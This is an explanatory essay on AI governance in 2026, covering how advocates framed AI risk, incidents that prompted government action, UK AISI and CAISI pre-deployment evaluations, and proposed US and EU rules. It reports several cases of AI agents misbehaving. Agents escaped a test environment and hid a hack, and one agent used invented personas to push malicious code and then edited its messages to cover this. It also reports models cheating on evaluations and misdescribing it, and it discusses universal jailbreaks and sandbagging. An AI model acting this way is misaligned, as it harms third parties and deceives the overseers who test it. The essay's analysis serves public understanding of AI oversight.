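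A bill from September 2026 gives Leicht some support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new government department for it, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A criminal law that cannot distinguish present products from future ones is imprecise in the way Leicht predicted. But legislators often introduce sweeping bills to start a debate and make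 them more precise later.

Pursuing AI rules without much public attention also has a poor record. Britain's ministers promised a frontier AI law in 2024, when few voters cared, and then postponed it. RAND experts helped write reporting rules for President Biden, which his successor revoked. Low public attention did help governments set up testing bodies, which had small budgets and threatened nobody, but it has been much less useful for imposing binding rules on companies that oppose them.

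McCoy's "yes and" holds for ordinary people, at least in experiments where headlines about extinction mostly didn't reduce worry about present harms. Activists have found it harder to combine the two concerns. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complained in February that the American left had largely refused to take AI's potential seriously. By September its writers were openly divided. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, wanted fear and aggressive regulation, while Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought executives' talk of apocalypse distracted from data centres and military AI. Both sides could probably support the same incident-reporting law, but it would be hard to get them to campaign together.

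Ford's advice has worked best on data centres, which drew the majorities that frontier safety never has. But those voters mostly wanted to stop something nearby, as Leicht would expect. Mass letter-writing on AI has produced little so far. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures. Friends of the Earth's 2005 climate campaign did far better. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed a climate law three years later. But by then most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

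Public anger can also be dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted in the forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. In Indiana, a councilman who had approved a data centre found bullet holes in his house and a note against data centres. Ford argues that an organised movement gives angry people something better to do. The attack on Altman's home is a difficulty for her argument, because the suspect had reportedly already found a peaceful movement. Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, fears that anger at AI could bring to power politicians who would use AI to dominate everyone else.

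### Extinction or national security?

Advocates can also change how they describe the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people and warnings about existential risk were the least likely. This result seems hard to reconcile with ControlAI's success, but the audiences were different. A politician who spends 45 minutes discussing extinction and sees a list of Nobel laureates may take the risk seriously even if someone who sees a single message does not.

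ControlAI has moved towards framing AI risk as a security issue. Its statement attributes the warning about extinction to experts and makes its own claim about national and global security. By July 2026, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's campaign to have AI formally recognised as a security threat, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

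Describing AI risk as a security threat has considerable advantages. Governments already have ministers, secret budgets and emergency plans for security threats, and politicians of all parties want to look serious about them. Security language can also cover loss of control. Peter Kyle, who renamed the British institute in February 2025, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs".

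But officials usually think of security as protection against an enemy, and a model that escapes its developers may not have an enemy behind it. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). A soldier can take control to mean that the machine fires when ordered, while someone who fears extinction may welcome a machine that sometimes refuses.

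Security arguments can also persuade politicians to support building more AI. In July 2026 researchers warned MPs that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A government that accepts this may reasonably want its own frontier models, which would add another competitor to the race to build them.

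Warnings about cyberattacks are narrower still, though they have a great advantage in that officials can watch a model break into a computer. But advocates who use one vivid danger to win support may get a rule that covers only that danger. The American order of June 2026, for example, left out models that are dangerous only in biology.

García Martínez gives another reason for plain speech, writing that someone who believes humanity faces extinction does nobody a favour by hiding that belief. In practical terms, a politician who later learns that the cyberattack was a pretext may not trust the next briefing.

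### Do shocks move governments more than arguments?

In 2026, several incidents showed politicians the risks of AI more forcefully than any briefing could. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability. Then OpenAI agents left a test environment and reached the open internet against explicit instructions. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the State Department, and another OpenAI agent took data from an Australian government website.

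The table sets these shocks beside what governments and legislators did next.

| Shock | Response | Risk it addressed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | American testing agreements in May; the June order | Mainly hacking | Timing, and the order's subject |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States; the White House accord | Loss of control; unintended hacking | Timing, and the accord's wording |
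| Visa applications | The Super Intelligence Force demands immediate reports | Unauthorised actions by agents | Direct |
| Australian data breach | Plans for a regulator that can issue fines | Late reporting; misaligned behaviour | Strong |

Australia is the clearest case, because its prime minister promised a regulator within months of learning about the breach. The American response to Mythos is more surprising, because it owed little to public alarm. Although the administration distrusted talk of "safety", it expanded its testing agreements within weeks. Bregman complains in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that no major news site put the model on its front page the day Anthropic announced it. If he is right, a demonstration can move officials even when most voters have not heard of it.

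Timing alone is weak evidence, though, and several causes coincided in September. Company leaders called for slower development in the same month as the bans, and an election was approaching. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills to fears of systems escaping human control, but the bills' sponsors already held strong views. In February, Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk. In March, Sobel had proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems, with ControlAI's help and the support of 11 other MPs.

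So argument and shock seem to have different effects. The political scientist John Kingdon described how advocates keep a solution ready until a crisis opens a "policy window" for it. ControlAI's briefings fit this description well. When agents escaped, an MP already had a bill and dozens of sympathetic colleagues, although the briefings had not caused the incidents or persuaded the government.

Persuasion has also led politicians to act without an accident. Two governments founded testing bodies in 2023, before any AI agent had broken into anything of note, because experts and executives had told them where the technology was heading. It helped that ChatGPT had shown ministers that AI was advancing quickly. This persuasion led to research and voluntary tests. The incidents of 2026 led to demands that companies report what had gone wrong, and Australia planned to punish those that did not.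 British ministers still resisted new duties for developers.

Shocks also draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. Officials focused on hacking after Mythos, and on monitoring and incident reports after the agents escaped. Monitoring and incident reports are useful against loss of control, because a government that hears about small failures has a better chance of preventing a large one. There has been no comparable AI incident involving biological misuse, which may be why the June order left it out. Britain promised its laboratory for detecting biological threats before any AI-assisted epidemic, but Covid had already shown ministers what an epidemic could do.

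## What can governments find out and enforce?

To prevent the next incident, a government has to learn what a model can do before its public release and have some way to act on what it learns. By 2026 the British and American testing bodies could measure several dangerous abilities fairly well, but neither could order a company to change or withhold a model. To keep two of Anthropic's models away from foreigners, the American government used export controls, which Congress had not designed for chatbots.

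### How does a pre-deployment evaluation work?

An evaluation starts with the developer's consent. UK AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major companies, as Country News notes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems, describes the main methods. Testers do not use every method for every risk, but a thorough evaluation might run like this:

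1. **Setting up.** The developer supplies the model and may switch off some safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer does not reveal what it knows.
2. **Automated questions.** Software asks hundreds of questions and marks the answers. UK AISI has private sets of more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry. Human experts got 38% right in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models have since scored up to 60% higher than the experts.
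3. **Agent tasks.** The model gets tools and a goal in a simulated environment, such as a copy of an office network.
4. **Attacks on safeguards.** Experts pose as malicious users and try to extract answers that the developer has trained the model to withhold.
5. **Studies with people.** Novices attempt a task with the model's help, and a comparison group attempts it without.
6. **Reporting.** Testers read the records of what the model did, look for errors and send their findings to the developer. They may also publish a summary.

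The last stage can be quick. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star.

### The 32-step attack

UK AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish the attack. The table adds later results from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and from a joint test that CAISI (2026) published in July.

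| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese model | 1 | 17 |
| Best American models by July | 6 to 7 | 28.5 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so luck could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the later version of Mythos also completed a second network, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before. A government that tests one version of a model before release may therefore not know what the next version can do.

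The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

UK AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the time by eight and the second by about 34. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the tests were too easy to measure the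 limit of its ability.

These results probably did not change Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, since the company had announced that decision before the institute published them. But they gave people outside Anthropic a reason to believe its warning, and security experts cited them widely. The institute used them to urge British organisations to install updates and control access to their systems. It also began work on harder test networks with active defenders.

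### Do safeguards hold?

UK AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they have attacked. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some safeguards have nevertheless become much harder to defeat. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known jailbreak. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Between the two releases, several developers trained models to refuse more reliably, added software that monitors conversations in real time, and began fixing weaknesses faster.

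The clearest case of government tests helping to change a product came in spring 2026, when UK AISI's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told reporters that developers try to fix what the testers find and then report back. The companies also run their own tests, so the institute is not solely responsible for stronger safeguards.

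Progress on safeguards has been very uneven. Biology is among the best protected subjects, and the same model may take much less time to jailbreak on another subject. Anyone who downloads an open model can easily remove its safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI (2026) introduced an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to break a model may not remain a good measure of its security.

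More capable models are not automatically safer. UK AISI found that models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more. A developer could therefore improve its safeguards if required to, which makes the case for requiring them stronger than it would be if all safeguards were equally weak.

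The study of novices had a more worrying result. People without a scientific background who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment as those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the model group a success rate of about 54%. The study's margin of error would put that rate between 41% and 66%.

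A workable plan does not guarantee a successful experiment. In UK AISI's internal studies, novices with a model also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better, though this may be because more diligent people asked it more questions. UK AISI did not attribute any particular company's decision to the studies. Safeguards have improved most in biology, so developers evidently take the danger seriously.

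### What did CAISI learn about Chinese models?

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also measured how much Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which may matter to a buyer but has little to do with catastrophe.

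The most informative of these evaluations is of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated about eight months. The estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On a well-known set of science questions, the model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 44% and 60%. A developer can choose which public tests to report, but it cannot prepare for a test it hasn't seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results.

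CAISI combined results from different tests using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

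Other testers found smaller gaps. UK AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind at hacking. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Neo Research, an Asian safety group, put DeepSeek V4 Pro three to six months behind. The estimates cover different abilities, so they do not contradict one another. But an official who expects to have eight months to prepare for a downloadable hacking model might have only four.

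Kimi K3 shows how short the delay can be. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it within days. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model to do so. Kimi K3 was far less reliable than Mythos, and it failed at the most serious kind of software attack in all 41 cases, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

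CAISI did not report that DeepSeek or Moonshot changed anything in response to its evaluations. The evaluations gave Senator Budd an argument for publishing more results, but they could do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

### Would a model try to escape?

An AI agent that escaped its operators would need to obtain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines, and keep the copies running. UK AISI tests these abilities on simplified tasks. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing lasting copies. A real escape would require success at several steps in a row without anyone noticing, so these success rates are not the probability that a model could escape.

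These tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. Finding out what it would do without being asked is harder. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had already seen something similar happen on the real internet.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

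In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking, so it had not broken out of its test environment. They had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within its limits, but it behaved the same way in some correctly configured runs. The institute could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The incident is still better evidence about loss of control than most laboratory results, because nobody had told the agent to deceive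 anyone.

UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and planned a review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Like the companies it tests, the institute disclosed the incident and arranged the review voluntarily.

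### Why a clean result proves little

Tests can make a model look either less or more dangerous than it is.

| Problem | Effect on the apparent danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tester uses weak tools or a small computing budget | Too low | Better tools raised one model's score on a hacking test by nearly 10 percentage points |
| The model hides its ability | Too low | Models can deliberately do badly when someone tells them to |
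| The model cheats | Too high | Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating tried it |
| The simulation is too easy | Too high | Nobody defended the network in the 32-step attack |

Hiding an ability is the most troubling of these, because a model might pass a safety test by deliberately underperforming. When UK AISI published its trends report, it had not found any model doing this without being instructed to. But models can sometimes recognise a test. In April 2026 the institute placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

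Testers can look for signs that a model is failing a test on purpose, either in what it writes or in its internal activity. Both methods became less accurate when UK AISI tried them on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because a genuine mistake can look like a deliberate one. Examining internal activity also requires access that the company has to agree to give.

Cheating makes tests overstate what a model can do, because a model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can do the task. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, when testers asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models. UK AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing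 results, but a hurried release may not leave time for this. CAISI has also found cheating and built a tool to search its old records for it.

Even an honest model could pass a safety test by luck. Suppose testers run 100 trials and see nothing dangerous. If the model misbehaved in 3% of such trials, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing nothing, so the testers cannot confidently rule out any rate below 3%. At a rate of 3%, the model would misbehave about 30,000 times in a million similar tasks.

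A test before public release also comes too late to prevent an accident during earlier internal use. After President Trump signed the June order on voluntary early access, the policy analyst Dave Kasten pointed out that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the American government knew about it. Secrecy makes tests less useful to outsiders. The trends report, for example, does not name the system whose safeguards were broken in ten minutes, so customers could not avoid it.

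### What happens without a law?

In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials seemed worried that the wrong people would use it for hacking. Transformer reported that they also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. The White House was therefore acting partly as a regulator and partly as a customer protecting its own supply.

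No law gave the White House authority to block the model, and officials had set no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but that risked making a bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In practice, a company now needed the government's approval before it could offer its product more widely, but it had no published standard to meet, no deadline for the government's answer and nowhere to appeal.

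Ball thought the June order was a mistake because it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he objected to officials keeping its details secret. Shakeel Hashim, who quoted Ball's remark about Mythos, concluded instead that Congress should write proper rules.

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos or Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole requirement on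 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises three problems:

- **The item.** The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code.
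- **The export.** A foreigner who types a question into a model receives an answer, not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that this kind of remote access was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power.
- **The reach.** One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

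An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, so the courts may never rule on whether it was lawful.

The reason for the letter was as doubtful as its legal basis. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too. It had a point, since UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has attacked. If a jailbreak is enough to justify a ban, the government could ban every leading model. Officials may have thought Mythos was a special case because its safeguards restricted unusually dangerous abilities, but they did not publish or explain the letter.

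Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the silence led people to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply-chain risk. It argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. Other developers could see what might happen to them. On 26 June a second company released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names.

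The episode shows that a government can stop a model within a day. But companies could not tell from it how to avoid another order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that developers and their customers were worried about further interventions.

### Which powers are on offer?

The table compares one law in force with two American bills and a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive.

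| Measure | Trigger | Evaluator | Sanction | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | The AI Office, which can use outside experts | Fines; limits on market access | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | An advanced model, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Independent auditors | The draft could not make a company follow an auditor's advice | Not passed |
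| Lieu–Obernolte bill | None that authorising CAISI would create | CAISI | None that authorising CAISI would create | Not passed |
| Amodei's November plan | Risky training or a much stronger model | Outside testers, some of them inside the companies | Government could block training | A proposal |

**The EU AI Office** has the strongest powers in force. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission, which includes the office, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The smaller company's fine would be 15% of its turnover, so the rule could burden small developers more. The Commission has also appointed a scientific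 panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to support enforcement.

The main objection is that the act may not cover the most worrying incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers agents that broke out of companies' test environments. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but it is unclear whether an agent that escapes from a laboratory test is being tested in the real world. The Commission may soon have to decide. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

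**The Obernolte–Trahan bill** began as a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its budget, and the job of licensing private auditors. The largest developers would have been audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe and whether it had followed its own plan. The draft did not require companies to obey the auditors, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

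In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Most of the opposition concerned this exchange. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and some senior Republicans thought it left the states too much power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that it did too little about advanced AI. Anton Leicht thought the bargain might be worth accepting, because it would start building a federal system while there was still time. Accepting it would be reasonable only if Congress would later strengthen that system, since the states could not regulate model development themselves in the meantime.

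The sponsors introduced the rules for frontier developers separately on 23 July, as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It also aims to set uniform national standards, so the argument about state laws continues. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

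Private auditors may not be the best choice either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a similar framework, points out that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could probably examine them faster and more independently than a new industry of auditors could. The framework discussed in the paper would require a CAISI test before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. In June, OpenAI also proposed a compulsory test with no power to block.

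CAISI's budget limits how thorough such a test can be. If five developers each released six models a year and CAISI's staff did nothing but test them, its present $10 million budget would allow about $333,000 per test. A budget of $100 million would allow about $3.3 million per test.

**The Lieu–Obernolte bill** would authorise CAISI in law. This would make CAISI harder to abolish, which matters for a body that lost two directors in four months. The main objection is that the bill would give CAISI no new power over companies, which could still refuse to hand over a model. The bill is also subject to the January deadline, although it should be the easier of the two to revive because it requires so little of companies.

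**Amodei's November plan**, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is the most demanding. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would address the danger Kasten identified, because officials could act while a model was still inside the company.

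Amodei had asked for less in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let the government block a model's deployment if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against overly broad powers. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would have covered models with dangerous abilities and used revenue and spending to identify the largest developers. Fines would have risen with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations, and state laws would have stayed in place until Congress passed something at least as strict, according to Quartz (2026).

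Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The plan is also difficult in practice, because officials can test a finished model before they block its release, but to block a training run they have to predict what the model will be able to do. Past trends are an unreliable guide, since Mythos and GPT-5.5 were much better at hacking than UK AISI's earlier trend would have suggested. The plan had no legal force in December 2026, but Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a small part of it by promising to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.
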